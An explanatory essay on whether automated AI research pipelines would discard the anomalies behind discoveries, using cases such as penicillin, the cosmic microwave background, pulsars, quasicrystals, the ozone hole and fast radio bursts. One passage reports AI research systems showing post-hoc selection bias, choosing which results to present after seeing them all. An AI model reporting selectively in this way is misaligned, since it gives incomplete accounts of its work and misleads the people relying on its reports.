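# Will automated research pipelines filter out the anomalies that drive scientific discovery?

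## What an anomaly is and how automated research handles data

Automated research is scientific work in which software, increasingly an AI system, makes most of the decisions between a question and a written report. Some of those decisions are about what to discard. Discarding spoiled samples saves a laboratory time, because they rarely contain anything worth studying. But an automated system might also discard the start of a discovery like penicillin, which began with a mouldy culture plate. Whether AI agents lose results of this kind matters in practice to anyone who builds or buys such a system, in chemistry or biology as much as in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

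People who work on these systems have described surprising results both as possible discoveries and as problems to fix. *Operationalizing Serendipity* (2025), which presents a group of cooperating AI agents for microscopy, argues that autonomous laboratories should leave room for lucky finds as well as automate the textbook scientific method. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects anecdotes about surprising results from AI systems, reports that in most of them the surprise was a problem researchers had to fix before rerunning the experiment.

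### Anomalies, outliers, artefacts and useful surprises

An anomaly is a result that conflicts with what the researcher, the theory or the model predicted, whatever its cause. An outlier is a data point far from the rest by some statistical measure, and may or may not be an anomaly. An artefact is an anomaly that comes from the instrument, the code or the procedure rather than the thing studied. A useful surprise is an anomaly that teaches something true and new about the thing studied when somebody follows it up.

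Suppose a robot grows one species of bacterium in 96 small wells. Ninety hold only nutrient broth, and six hold broth with rising doses of an antibiotic. The robot measures growth by shining light through each well to see how cloudy it is. The prediction is that the ninety will go cloudy and that the six will stay clearer the higher the dose. The well with the highest dose turns out perfectly clear. A simple statistical test flags it as an outlier because its reading is far from most of the others, but it fits the prediction, so it is not an anomaly. The well with the second-highest dose is as cloudy as the ninety. This is an anomaly because it contradicts the prediction, but a test for outliers will miss it because the reading is close to most of the others. A bubble may have scattered the light, in which case the reading is an artefact. Or the well may contain a mutant that breaks down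 the antibiotic by a route nobody has described, which would be a useful surprise once somebody had worked out the route.

The bubble and the mutant produce the same number in the data file. A filter for outliers deletes the clear well, whose reading was valid, and keeps the cloudy one without flagging it. Repeating the experiment with fresh bacteria would not show which of the two caused the reading, because both would most likely disappear. Growing cells from the cloudy well again with the antibiotic would show this, but only if the robot has kept the plate.

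Not every anomaly turns out to be an error or a new discovery. Some are real effects that other people described years ago, and some are never explained. Papers also use the term differently. *InquiTree* (2026), a test of AI agents on long research tasks, defines anomaly detection as identifying outliers and rejecting plausible but false results. An agent that passes such a test can catch errors, but it may still be poor at keeping unusual results that are real.

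### Serendipity

Serendipity is a valuable finding that the researcher was not looking for or reached by an unplanned route. Horace Walpole, who coined the word in 1754, used it only for discoveries of things the discoverers were not looking for. Robert Merton, the sociologist who brought the word into the social sciences, thought this too narrow. In 1948 he described the pattern as the observation of an "unanticipated, anomalous, and strategic datum" that prompts new theory. His description shifts attention from what the researcher wanted to the observation's value for later research.

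Yaqub (2017), in *Serendipity*, sorted more than a hundred cases from Merton's archive by whether the researcher had a defined problem in mind and whether the discovery solved that problem or a different one. In Walpolian cases, a targeted search solves a different problem. Buchner was looking for a way to extract proteins from bacteria when he found that yeast extract without any living cells still turns sugar into alcohol. In Mertonian cases, the researcher solves the intended problem by an unplanned route. Goodyear had spent a decade trying to make rubber withstand heat when he let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove and got the result he wanted. In the remaining cases, the researcher had no particular problem in mind. Bushian discoveries, named after the science administrator Vannevar Bush, meet an existing need. A patient taking a new antihistamine for hives told the doctor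 that the ride to the surgery no longer brought on nausea, which revealed a remedy for motion sickness. In Stephanian discoveries, named after the economist Paula Stephan, the researcher finds the solution before learning of the problem. Benedictus dropped a flask whose fragments held together, and only afterwards learned how badly flying glass injured people in car accidents.

These types are not equally hard for a pipeline with a stated objective. Goodyear's accident scores well on his objective because the rubber withstands heat. Buchner's scores as a failure because fermenting sugar does not help develop a method of protein extraction.

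Yaqub also describes how such finds come about. Theory makes an event stand out, observers differ in what they notice, errors produce things nobody would have tried, and networks carry an observation to somebody who can use it. Automation helps observation, because robots log their experiments in far more detail than most human scientists do, according to the OECD's *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science*. But it can also remove useful errors. Many researchers had irradiated bacteria and their viruses with ultraviolet light and counted the survivors, and the careful ones always worked under the same lighting. Kelner and Dulbecco were sloppier and only sometimes left their plates near the window, so they discovered that daylight changes how many survive. A robot that treats every plate alike will keep reproducing the careful researchers' result. However, the biologist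 Salvador Luria recommended untidy experiments only to people who knew where the untidiness lay, so that they could trace an odd result back to it, and a robot's detailed log is well suited to that.

These cases illustrate types but cannot be used to estimate how common each type is. Yaqub required only that a story be plausible, and Merton suspected that many of the stories in his collection were exaggerated or legendary.

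### Why scientists set most anomalies aside

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that discovery starts with anomalies, but he also explained why researchers are mostly right to leave them alone. In Kuhn's chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a discovery begins when somebody notices that nature has violated an expectation. Researchers then explore the anomaly, more or less extensively, until the theory has changed so that the odd result is expected. Most research is instead what Kuhn calls normal science, which is solving puzzles within a theory that everyone involved takes for granted. If a scientist fails to solve a puzzle, colleagues blame the scientist, not the theory.

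*The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the book that contains the chapter, gives a good example of why this is often reasonable. For sixty years after Newton's original computation, his theory predicted only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point at which the moon comes closest to the earth. A few people proposed changing the inverse-square law of gravity, but no one took them very seriously, and in 1750 Clairaut showed that the mathematics had been wrong and the law could stand. By the definitions above, the discrepancy was an artefact, produced by the calculation rather than the telescope. Physicists were equally patient with a discrepancy in Mercury's motion, which disappeared only when general relativity replaced Newton's theory. The moon's discrepancy was much larger than Mercury's, but it taught physicists nothing new about gravity.

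Kuhn concluded that a scientist who stops to investigate every anomaly will seldom get significant work done. He doubted that there is a general rule for deciding which anomalies deserve the effort. But he thought scientists have more reason to pursue an anomaly if it calls a basic principle of the theory into question or delays something practical, as errors in astronomy delayed calendar reform.

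Kuhn also argued that noticing an anomaly takes a precise expectation, and that the same expectation makes the anomaly hard to see. He cited a 1949 experiment in which the psychologists Bruner and Postman showed playing cards to people very briefly, mixing a few impossible cards, such as a red six of spades, with normal ones. At first people named the impossible cards as ordinary ones without hesitation. With longer exposures most grew uneasy and then got them right, but even at forty times the exposure that normal cards needed, people still failed on more than 10 per cent of the impossible ones. Somebody who had never seen a pack of cards would have found nothing odd in any of them. Likewise, a pipeline that makes no predictions has nothing for a result to conflict with.

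### From question to report

An automated research pipeline is a chain of steps from question to report in which software or research agents make most of the decisions. A research agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that plans, runs and interprets experiments through tools, with little or no human direction. By itself a language model only turns input into text. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop to work in, so that a line of text can become a running program or a command to an instrument, and the result can come back as the next input. (Some papers also use "scaffold" for the starter code that a human hands to the agent.)

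An automated research pipeline usually starts with a model that proposes questions and drops those that look too much like published work. An agent then plans an experiment and runs it, in code or on laboratory hardware. Software cleans the data by removing failed runs, filling gaps and cutting readings outside a permitted range. The agent computes the planned measures, draws plots and chooses which result to build on. It then writes a paper, which another model may review. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete pipeline of this sort for machine learning, and the survey *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) covers others that work with laboratory equipment. Some pipelines include people. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a scientist sets the direction, agents carry out limited investigations, and separate agents audit the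 record. In all of these designs, most steps pass on only part of what they receive.

The OECD essay describes the loop of a "robot scientist" more formally. The system assigns a probability to each of a set of hypotheses, looks for an efficient experiment to test them, has a robot run it, updates the probabilities to fit the result, and repeats until resources run out or only one theory is left. Under Bayes's rule, the new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability times the probability of the result under that hypothesis, divided by the sum of those products for all the hypotheses. That division can hide an anomaly. Suppose the system assigns hypotheses A and B a probability of 50 per cent each and runs a yes-or-no test. The answer is yes, which had a probability of one in 1,000 under A and one in 10,000 under B. A's probability rises to 91 per cent, so the system appears close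 to an answer, although the result was very unlikely under both hypotheses. The only sign of this is the divisor, 0.00055, which is lost if the software passes on only the new probabilities.

### Recorded, noticed, followed up, reported

Before an anomaly can become a discovery, a person or a system must record it, notice it, follow it up and report it. A pipeline can fail at any of these steps, and fixing one does not fix the others.

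An anomaly is filtered out when a rule removes it at the first step, before anyone could have looked at it. Barry Marshall's laboratory was trying to grow a bacterium from the human stomach, and threw out its plates if they showed no growth after 48 hours, because the genus Marshall had in mind grows in two days. The laboratory discarded the evidence this way for months, and better analysis at a later stage would not have recovered it. The remedy is to keep the raw material for longer or to change the rule. Sometimes the anomaly is lost even earlier, in the choice of measurement, and then storing every result would not reveal it. Priestley and Lavoisier tested a new gas, oxygen, by mixing it with nitric oxide in a fixed proportion and measuring what remained. They got about the same figure as for ordinary air and took the gas for a form of air. Much later, Priestley tried four times as much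 nitric oxide, and almost no gas remained.

Overlooking an anomaly is different, because the anomaly is there to be seen. Cathode-ray equipment was common in European laboratories by the 1890s, and Kuhn infers that a number of experimenters must have been producing X-rays for some time without knowing it. Writing down a prediction beforehand and routinely comparing it with the result helps catch such anomalies, whereas storing more data does not. Pathologists do something similar when they follow a fixed and complete procedure for examining a body, whatever they suspect caused the death.

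A researcher can also notice an anomaly without acting on it. At least one physicist before Roentgen saw the glow that led to X-rays but did not pursue it, and better detection would not have changed that. An agent in the same position may well note that a figure looks odd and then carry on with its plan. To follow up, it needs time, budget and an instruction that permits detours.

An anomaly can survive all this and still be left out of the report. Scheele prepared oxygen before Priestley did, but his work was published only after others had repeatedly announced the gas, and it had no effect on the course of events. In automated systems, selective reporting is a more likely cause than late publication. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found four failures in current AI research systems, including post-hoc selection bias, which means choosing which results to present after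 seeing them all. Attaching a full list of runs to the report would expose this bias.

Nobody can distinguish these failures by reading only the finished paper, since each produces a paper with no anomaly in it. Anyone judging a pipeline has to check the raw data, then the agent's notes, then the list of experiments it ran next.

### The comparison with human researchers

These stories are all about human scientists, several of them among the best of their time. A pipeline that loses anomalies is therefore worse than a human team only if the team would have lost fewer with the same samples and hours. Kuhn and Yaqub show that people discard anomalies but not how often. History is a poor guide to the rate because there are no stories about the plates that nobody went back to.

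A fair comparison also has to consider scientists as a group, because people apply their own rules unevenly and differ from one another. Marshall's bacterium grew because the plates were left in the incubator by mistake over an Easter weekend, for five days instead of two. In Yaqub's retelling, some 500 people watched Ramsay pass a current through his newly discovered gases in 1912, and only Georges Claude saw that one of them would make a lamp. A thousand copies of one agent with the same instructions may all miss the same thing, so a pipeline could match the average scientist and still find less than a thousand scientists would. However, an engineer can correct a rule in every copy at once and run the new version on whatever data the old version stored, which Marshall's laboratory could not do with the plates it had thrown out.

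## Discoveries that began as an error or an odd reading

Penicillin, the cosmic microwave background, pulsars and quasicrystals each began with a result that looked like a spoiled sample, a fault or a mistake. The discoverers left accounts of what they expected and saw, so each anomaly can be followed through the four steps to see where a pipeline would have lost it. Other people had probably come across three of the four effects earlier and did not pursue them.

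### Penicillin

In 1928 the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming was studying variants of staphylococcus, a common cause of infected wounds, at St Mary's Hospital in London. He kept culture plates on the bench and opened them from time to time, so microbes from the air often got in. But the staphylococci around one large colony of mould had turned transparent and were evidently dissolving, as Fleming reported in *On the Antibacterial Action of Cultures of a Penicillium* (1929).

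Fleming tested one dull explanation, that moulds in general inhibit bacteria, by growing other moulds in broth, including eight strains of *Penicillium*. Only one produced the antibacterial substance, and it matched the mould from the plate. A good sample of that mould's broth stopped staphylococci from growing even when he diluted it 500 or 800 times, and 20 cubic centimetres injected into a rabbit did no more harm than plain broth.

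Fleming's colleagues had little reason to be impressed by his mould. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Fleming (1945) recalled that bacteriologists of his generation all learned that one microbe can hold back another, and saw examples almost every week. He thought this familiarity "hindered rather than helped" the study of antibiotics. Fleming had practice that the others lacked. In 1921 he had discovered lysozyme, a substance in tears and egg white that dissolves some bacteria, and much the same technique worked on the mould.

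Penicillin took more than a decade to gain acceptance. Fleming could not purify the unstable substance. He sent the mould to anyone who asked for it, but nobody else could purify the substance either, according to *The Discovery of Penicillin*. In 1930 Cecil Paine, a pathologist in Sheffield, successfully treated newborns' eye infections with penicillin, as Henry (2019) notes in *Etymologia*, but little came of it. Interest revived only in 1940, when Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's group at Oxford published results from mouse experiments that used Fleming's strain.

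Blake's *The Penicillin Myth* collects reasons to doubt the popular story that a spore drifted in through an open window while Fleming was on holiday. The laboratory window was rarely if ever open, and the spore more likely came up the stairs from a laboratory below that collected moulds. Fleming later dated the find to 3 September, but the first penicillin experiment in his notebook is from 30 October. The most serious problem is that penicillin kills bacteria only while they are growing, so it cannot dissolve colonies that have already formed. Several people tried to reproduce the plate by adding mould or penicillin to grown colonies, and failed.

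Historians have two main explanations for Fleming's discovery of penicillin. Ronald Hare, who had worked in Fleming's department, reproduced the plate by putting bacteria and mould on it together and leaving it out of the incubator, below 20°C, for four or five days, so that the mould got ahead of the bacteria. Weather records show a suitable cool spell during Fleming's holiday. Robert Root-Bernstein, a physiologist, proposed instead that Fleming was testing everything he could find for lysozyme, tried the mould as one more sample, and was surprised when it acted on bacteria that resist lysozyme. Blake prefers the second account because it needs fewer coincidences, but took the notebook details from Hare's and Root-Bernstein's books, according to a reply to a reader at Asimov Press. The difference matters for automation because Root-Bernstein's account attributes penicillin to routine screening,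 which machines do well, while Hare's depends on a fluke that few laboratories would ever produce.

Fleming himself may also have rejected the plate at first. Sand (2019), in *Did Alexander Fleming Deserve the Nobel Prize?*, quotes the biographer Gwyn Macfarlane as saying that Fleming examined the plate, saw nothing interesting and discarded it. The plate happened to escape the disinfectant, and he noticed the effect only when he picked it out of the tray to show a visitor. Hare remembered that the rest of the department glanced at the plate and forgot it.

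Others had seen moulds hold back bacteria half a century earlier. Foster and Raoult, in *Early descriptions of antibiosis*, quote William Roberts, who wrote in 1874 that bacteria would hardly grow in liquid where *Penicillium* was flourishing. In October 1875 the physicist John Tyndall exposed 100 tubes of hay, turnip and beef infusion to the air. He found that wherever the mould formed a thick layer, the bacteria died or went dormant and sank. Tyndall called the effect "very capricious", and later scientists ignored it.

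Ernest Duchesne, a French student, described a contest between mould and bacteria in an 1897 thesis. Some writers credit him with discovering penicillin, but Shama (2016) argues in *La moisissure et la bactérie* that they are wrong. Shama's summary, *Is that Penicillin or Pénicilline?*, explains that only eight of some 350 species of *Penicillium* make penicillin, and that penicillin kills guinea pigs, whereas Duchesne's mould cured them. Roberts and Tyndall saw the same kind of effect as Fleming, but nobody can now say whether the same substance caused it.

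### The cosmic microwave background

Radio engineers state noise as a temperature, in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), because every warm object gives off radio waves. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were preparing a horn-shaped antenna at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey for astronomy. They wanted to measure absolute brightness, so they had to account for every source of noise. Wilson (2008), in *Two astronomical discoveries*, says they expected 2.3 K from the atmosphere and about 1 K from the antenna's walls. They compared the antenna with a reference source cooled to about 5 K in liquid helium. The antenna should have looked colder than the reference, but it looked hotter.

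This was hard to explain away as a bad reference, because nothing sitting in liquid helium could be colder than the helium. Penzias and Wilson went through the other possibilities:

- **The atmosphere.** They tipped the antenna from straight up to near the horizon, so that it looked through more and more air. The signal rose just as it should if the air overhead contributed 2.2 to 2.4 K.
- **New York City.** They scanned the horizon and found only a little interference.
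- **The Milky Way and other radio sources.** Extrapolating from lower frequencies gave far too little noise.
- **The antenna.** They measured losses in the same kind of copper waveguide, taped the seams, and removed a pair of pigeons and their droppings.

Wilson says that the cleaning and taping together made "only a minor improvement", though many retellings treat the pigeons as the main suspected cause of the noise. He and Penzias learned more by waiting. They wanted to finish another measurement before taking anything apart, so they left the problem alone for almost nine months. By then the earth had gone most of the way around the sun, and charged particles from a 1962 nuclear test had largely dispersed, but the noise had not changed.

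During a telephone call about something else, Penzias mentioned the noise to the astronomer Bernard Burke. Burke had heard from a friend about a talk by Jim Peebles at Johns Hopkins, and he suggested calling Robert Dicke's group at Princeton. Dicke, Peebles and colleagues (1965) proposed that the noise was radiation left over from a hot early universe. In their own letter in the same journal issue, Penzias and Wilson reported a total of 6.7 K and attributed 2.3 K to the atmosphere and 0.9 K to the antenna, which left 3.5 ± 1.0 K unexplained. They mentioned the cosmological explanation in one sentence. Wilson preferred the rival steady-state theory, in which the universe had no hot beginning, and wanted the measurement to stand even if the cosmology turned out to be wrong.

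Astronomers accepted the result quickly. Within about a year, seven measurements were consistent with 3 K, although it took more than a decade to show that the radiation had the exact spectrum the theory required.

At least five earlier sets of measurements had detected the same radiation. In 1941 Andrew McKellar calculated a temperature of 2.3 K from how cyanogen molecules in space absorb starlight. The University of Manchester's *Discovery of the CMB* recounts that the figure became well known, but that a standard 1950 textbook said it had "a very restricted meaning". In 1955 Emile Le Roux found 3 ± 2 K across the whole sky, according to *The Cosmic Microwave Background*. Two years later Tigran Shmaonov, a graduate student at the Pulkovo Observatory, published 4 ± 3 K in a Soviet journal of instruments. *Cosmology* (2026) reports that Shmaonov studied possible sources of noise carefully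 and that the signal was the same in every direction.

The other two came from Bell Laboratories. In 1959 a team there measured 18 K in a test system, slightly more than it had expected. According to Wilson, the team made the figures add up by attributing 2 K to radiation from the ground, though the design implied less than 0.1 K, and by assuming the amplifier was noisier than its makers believed. In 1961 Ed Ohm added up the contributions from the parts of another system and predicted 18.9 K, but consistently measured 22.2 K. The gap was within the uncertainty of the sum, so Ohm did not treat it as significant, a decision that *The Beginning and Evolution of the Universe* (2007) considers proper.

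If Le Roux's and Shmaonov's errors were independent standard errors, combining their results gives 3.3 ± 1.7 K, which is only about two standard errors above zero. A careful reader of both papers would have had reason to build a better instrument, but not to claim a discovery. Penzias had a similar reason. He knew about the extra 2 K from 1959 and built the helium reference partly to improve on that experiment, so the discovery was less of an accident than people often suppose.

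The theorists had a better chance, because George Gamow had predicted the radiation about twenty years earlier. But *The exploration of the unknown* (2009) reports that everyone had forgotten this by 1965. Two Soviet theorists, Doroshkevich and Novikov, knew Ohm's paper but misread it and attributed the excess to the atmosphere. Yakov Zel'dovich argued from the same paper that any such radiation must be colder than 1 K.

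### Pulsars

In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, now Bell Burnell, was a doctoral student at Cambridge looking for quasars, very bright and distant objects whose radio signals twinkle. She knew the telescope well because she had helped build it. She recalls in *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?* (1979) putting up more than a thousand posts and stringing over 2,000 antennas between them. The telescope's output was a pen trace on paper, and she expected to find two kinds of signal in it, twinkling sources and man-made interference.

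She also found what she called a "bit of scruff", which fitted neither. It sometimes took up only a quarter of an inch in 400 feet of chart, or about one part in 19,000, according to slides from a talk by Bell Burnell. The Science Museum's *For she's a jolly good fellow* says she could have dismissed it as interference but decided to investigate. The signal kept coming from the same patch of sky, and running the chart paper faster showed that it was a series of regular pulses about 1.3 seconds apart.

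The slides list the explanations that the Cambridge group then ruled out. Local interference would follow the working day, but this signal reappeared about four minutes earlier each day, as the stars do. A separate telescope and receiver picked up the same pulses, which ruled out faulty equipment. The way the signal had spread out as it travelled put the source about 200 light years away, far outside the solar system. The group jokingly named it LGM-1, for Little Green Men, but a transmitter on a planet would move as the planet circled its star, and the spacing of the pulses showed no such motion. Bell Burnell and her colleagues then found three more sources.

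The group published in February 1968, and astronomers soon agreed that the sources were rapidly spinning neutron stars, the collapsed remains of larger stars. Here, too, people had almost made the discovery. Bell Burnell acknowledges these near-misses in *Reflections on the discovery of pulsars and lessons for today* but does not discuss them.

### Quasicrystals

A beam of electrons passing through a crystal makes a pattern of sharp points. In 1982, physicists believed that only a regularly repeating arrangement of atoms could produce such a pattern. Such an arrangement can look the same after a half, third, quarter or sixth of a turn, but not after a fifth or a tenth, for much the same reason that regular pentagons cannot tile a floor.

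On 8 April 1982 Dan Shechtman, working at what is now the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), photographed a pattern that looked the same after each tenth of a turn. He wrote "10 Fold ???" beside plate 1725 in his logbook. The sample was an aluminium alloy in which 14 per cent of the atoms were manganese, according to NIST's *The Nobel Moment*. Manganese made up about 25 per cent of its weight, and the alloy had no practical use because it turns brittle beyond several per cent of manganese. Shechtman had started from a sensible comparison with a known compound and then "ran wild, from a practical point of view", he writes in the IUCr's *Tribute to the support groups in the quasicrystal discovery*.

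The ordinary explanation was twinning, in which several normal crystals grow together at an angle and their overlapping patterns look like a forbidden one. Shechtman looked for twins and found none. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, was not persuaded and spent the last decade of his life trying to prove that quasicrystals were twins. In Nordic Life Science's *Dan Shechtman* (2011), Shechtman advises people who get an unexpected result to ask whether they are experts, check repeatedly, and then listen to criticism but stand their ground.

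Shechtman labels 1982 to 1987 "Years of rejection" in his Nobel lecture slides, but editors were not the main cause of the delay. *Physical Review Letters* received the paper on 9 October 1984 and printed it on 12 November. The thirty months before that went mostly on finding colleagues who would take the pattern seriously and working out a structure that could produce it. Shechtman won the Nobel prize in 2011. By then textbooks had to change, because ordered solids need not repeat regularly, as *Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals* (Physics Today, 2011) explained.

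### Where a pipeline with a fixed goal would have lost them

If a pipeline had taken over each of these projects with its original objective and no instructions about surprises, it would probably have lost all four anomalies, though not all at the same step.

An automated pipeline could lose a discovery like penicillin at the recording stage. A system that studies staphylococcus has good reason to count a mouldy plate as a failed run and drop it before analysis. If it photographed each plate first, it would keep a better record than Fleming, who wrote nothing down for two months, either because he neglected to or because he had nothing worth recording. A dated image and a temperature log would settle most of the disagreement between Hare and Root-Bernstein.

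The microwave background would most likely have got through the first two steps, because an engineer's noise budget is an explicit prediction and software compares a sum with a measurement more reliably than people do. Follow-up is the weak step. An extra 3 K does not stop a satellite link from working, so that goal would not justify spending nine months on the discrepancy. Automatic calibration also often includes an adjustable constant that absorbs any unexplained remainder, an adjustment the 1959 team made by hand. A pipeline would have had an advantage in finding the explanation. Gamow's prediction and Shmaonov's paper were both in print, and a system that searches the literature in several languages might have connected them to the noise without a lucky telephone call.

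A program that sorted signals into twinkling and interference would have hidden Bell's scruff by giving it one of those two labels. The scruff took up only one part in 19,000 of the chart, so the mistake would not have shown up in the program's overall accuracy. But once someone had thought to look for other smudges that kept sidereal time, software would have searched the miles of stored chart faster than Bell could.

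An automated pipeline might have missed the quasicrystal. An optimiser looking for useful alloys would have stopped adding manganese when the ribbon became brittle, so sample 1725 would never have been made. Even with the sample, software that matches patterns to a list of permitted symmetries could have returned the nearest permitted one. But a pipeline might have reported the pattern sooner than a researcher, because it has no reputation to lose. The argument with Pauling would then have started earlier, though it would have been no easier to win.

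### What the cases share, and why they give no rate

All four discoverers had a definite expectation, and for all but Fleming it was precise enough that the result flatly contradicted it. They also knew their equipment or methods unusually well. Penzias had built the helium reference, Bell had helped to put up the telescope, Fleming had spent years on lysozyme, and Shechtman was an expert in electron microscopy. This made them harder to fool and made their results easier to check, since they could rule out the most common errors without asking for a new instrument. Each also had some slack. Fleming did not have to clear his bench promptly, and Shechtman was free to make alloys that had no practical use.

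These four cases are not evidence that following up odd results usually leads to a discovery. Fleming told an audience at Harvard, in a lecture that Blake quotes, that an extraordinary appearance is usually "a false alarm that leads to nothing". We remember these cases because they ended in discoveries, three of which won Nobel prizes for the person who first saw the effect. Someone who spent nine months on antenna noise and traced it to a loose joint would not be among them.

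The cases also don't show how many useful surprises people miss. The same four stories would exist whether scientists catch half of all useful surprises or one in a thousand. The microwave background comes closest to providing a figure. Five sets of measurements contained it before Penzias and Wilson's, so one in six led to the discovery. But historians looked for the other five only because the sixth succeeded. The six also weren't equal chances, because several of the early measurements were too imprecise to justify a claim.

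Still, the one-in-six figure is a useful corrective when judging a pipeline. A pipeline that let Ohm's 3.3 K pass would have done no worse than Ohm, who was a very careful experimenter.

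## When software screened the data: the ozone hole, radio bursts and an odd star

People read the plates, charts and photographs behind penicillin, pulsars and quasicrystals, so we can only guess what a program would have done with them. Programs did screen the data on the Antarctic ozone hole, fast radio bursts and a star that dims erratically before anybody recognised the anomalies. These cases are closer to an automated research pipeline, although the programs followed fixed rules and could not reason about what they rejected.

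### The ozone hole

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light from the sun. Scientists measure the amount overhead in Dobson units; 100 units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. The first Antarctic measurements, in the 1950s, showed about 300 units in spring, according to the US agency NOAA. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that early-spring ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by almost half in ten years, according to EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer*. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole continent since 1978, so people wondered how NASA had missed the decline.

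Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, denied the usual explanation that NASA's computer threw the low readings away. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim kept hearing this story from colleagues, none of whom could supply any facts, so he wrote to NASA and printed McPeters's reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). McPeters wrote that the software was designed so that "data are never just thrown out". It flagged doubtful values as possibly wrong, including any reading below 180 Dobson units, but kept them. McPeters blamed the myth on a colleague who had not been directly involved in the processing and gave a wrong answer on a television programme.

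The threshold came from the way the program worked. The satellite measured ultraviolet sunlight scattered back from the atmosphere, and such readings do not give a stable answer unless the program starts with an estimate of how ozone varies with height. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, explain that the program used 21 standard profiles, with totals from 200 to 650 units. It could not reliably convert a reading far outside that range. The team also needed an automatic check, because the instrument made about 50 million measurements a year and a small fraction were bad. Nobody had reported a reliable value below 180 before 1983.

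NASA was processing its data about nine months late, and when it reached October 1983, in the middle of 1984, the number of flags for low ozone jumped. According to Bhartia and McPeters, the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. They ruled out a fault in the satellite and then looked for a ground measurement to compare with. The only one they had came from the South Pole, where the station reported about 300 units and the satellite less than 180. The station's figure was wrong because its staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths, but nobody knew that yet. Halley Bay had correct figures, but the British did not send them to the international archive. The team had to wait for the South Pole's readings from October 1984, which agreed with the satellite. In December it submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague the following August, and Farman's paper came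 out in between.

Farman remembered it differently. In an oral-history interview, quoted by a reader under an article on the climate blog RealClimate, he said the program had flagged something like 70 per cent of the October data but "no-one was looking at it". Farman did not work at NASA, and Bhartia and McPeters were defending their own team. The best evidence is the abstract, which shows that the team had the low values and took them seriously five months before the British paper. Only the team's own recollections support the claim that somebody noticed the flags within hours. The record therefore contradicts the story that the computer deleted the data, and makes it unlikely that NASA examined the low values only because of Farman's paper.

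If the team's account is right, the flag caused very little of the delay. About 22 months passed between the readings of October 1983 and the talk in Prague. About eight of those months went to the backlog, four to waiting for a second Antarctic spring, two to preparing the abstract and eight to waiting for the conference. Faster software would have shortened the backlog, but no software could have corrected the wrong South Pole reading.

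A letter from Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, might have helped NASA's satellite team assess its flagged ozone readings. In October 1983 he wrote to a NASA balloon group to ask whether satellites could confirm values of around 200 units at Halley Bay. Somebody there forwarded the letter, but Bhartia and McPeters found no record that it reached the satellite team. In a comment at RealClimate, Shanklin says he also asked the people who ran NASA's satellite comparisons, and that "fortunately" nobody replied. The satellite team had not yet processed the relevant month, but with a British figure on file, it would have had an independent measurement for comparison when the flags appeared.

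A more basic weakness of the threshold was that it tested one reading at a time. Values near 200 units had turned up over Antarctica since 1970, so another one was not very surprising, but the downward trend was. Shanklin's early work at the Survey included checking and correcting the ozone data, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. He plotted the lowest spring value for each year, and the plot convinced Farman that something was happening. A flag set at 180 units does not trigger until ozone has fallen 40 per cent from 300. A check on the yearly minimum could have drawn attention to the decline earlier, although NASA had reason to distrust small trends because both of its ozone instruments had degraded within a year of launch.

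NASA also had an earlier hint. In 1978 Thomas Kleespies, a junior programmer, plotted where the software had failed to produce an ozone value from an older satellite's data for 1970 and 1971. The failures caused by improbably low ozone were mostly over Antarctica. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls that the senior scientists debated the plot for most of an hour without resolving it. He calls the plot an early sign of ozone destruction. That may be too generous, since nobody at the time could tell low ozone from measurement error. Still, the team recorded and noticed the anomaly, but nobody was responsible for following it up.

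If nobody reads the flags, a flagged value drops out of the analysis just as a deleted one would. Farman suggested that the program should report each month how much data it had disregarded. Unlike deletion, though, a flag can be undone. When NASA's team wanted to map the hole, it extended the standard profiles below 200 units and reprocessed the readings. The resulting map has the same basic pattern as one made decades later with correct profiles. Farman thought NASA had been careless but gave it credit for keeping the data, saying "at least they didn't delete it".

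### The first fast radio burst

A fast radio burst is a flash of radio waves that lasts a few thousandths of a second and comes from far outside our galaxy. On the way here it passes through thin clouds of electrons, which slow the low frequencies more than the high ones. Astronomers call the total amount of this material the dispersion measure (electrons per cubic centimetre, multiplied by distance in parsecs). The delay in milliseconds between two frequencies, given in gigahertz, is

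delay ≈ 4.15 × dispersion measure × (1/f_low² − 1/f_high²).

The first known burst had a dispersion measure of 375, so the lowest frequency the telescope recorded arrived about a third of a second after the highest. Most interference from nearby equipment reaches the telescope at all its frequencies at once. Searches use this difference to tell bursts from interference.

*A bright millisecond radio burst of extragalactic origin* (Lorimer, Bailes and colleagues, 2007) describes a burst found in a survey that the Parkes telescope in Australia had recorded in 2000 and 2001. Other astronomers had already searched the survey thoroughly for the regular pulses of pulsars. Duncan Lorimer and Maura McLaughlin wanted to look for single pulses instead, because McLaughlin had recently used that method to find a dozen neutron stars that the usual search had missed. Their undergraduate student Ash Narkevic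 went through the plots by eye. Almost every signal was interference, a known pulsar or too faint to judge, but the burst fit none of these categories.

Software had already removed part of the burst. To remove interference, the group added up the 96 frequency channels for each millisecond and dropped every sample more than three standard deviations from the expected sum, which discarded about 5 per cent of the data. The telescope recorded 13 neighbouring patches of sky at once, called beams, and the burst was by far the strongest in one of them. Lorimer, McLaughlin and Bailes (2024) recall in *The discovery and significance of fast radio bursts* that the burst overloaded the electronics in that beam and the software labelled it interference. Narkevic saw a weaker copy from another beam, which a telescope with only the first beam would not have recorded. Lorimer and Matthew Bailes found the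 strongest copy only later, when they re-examined the data together.

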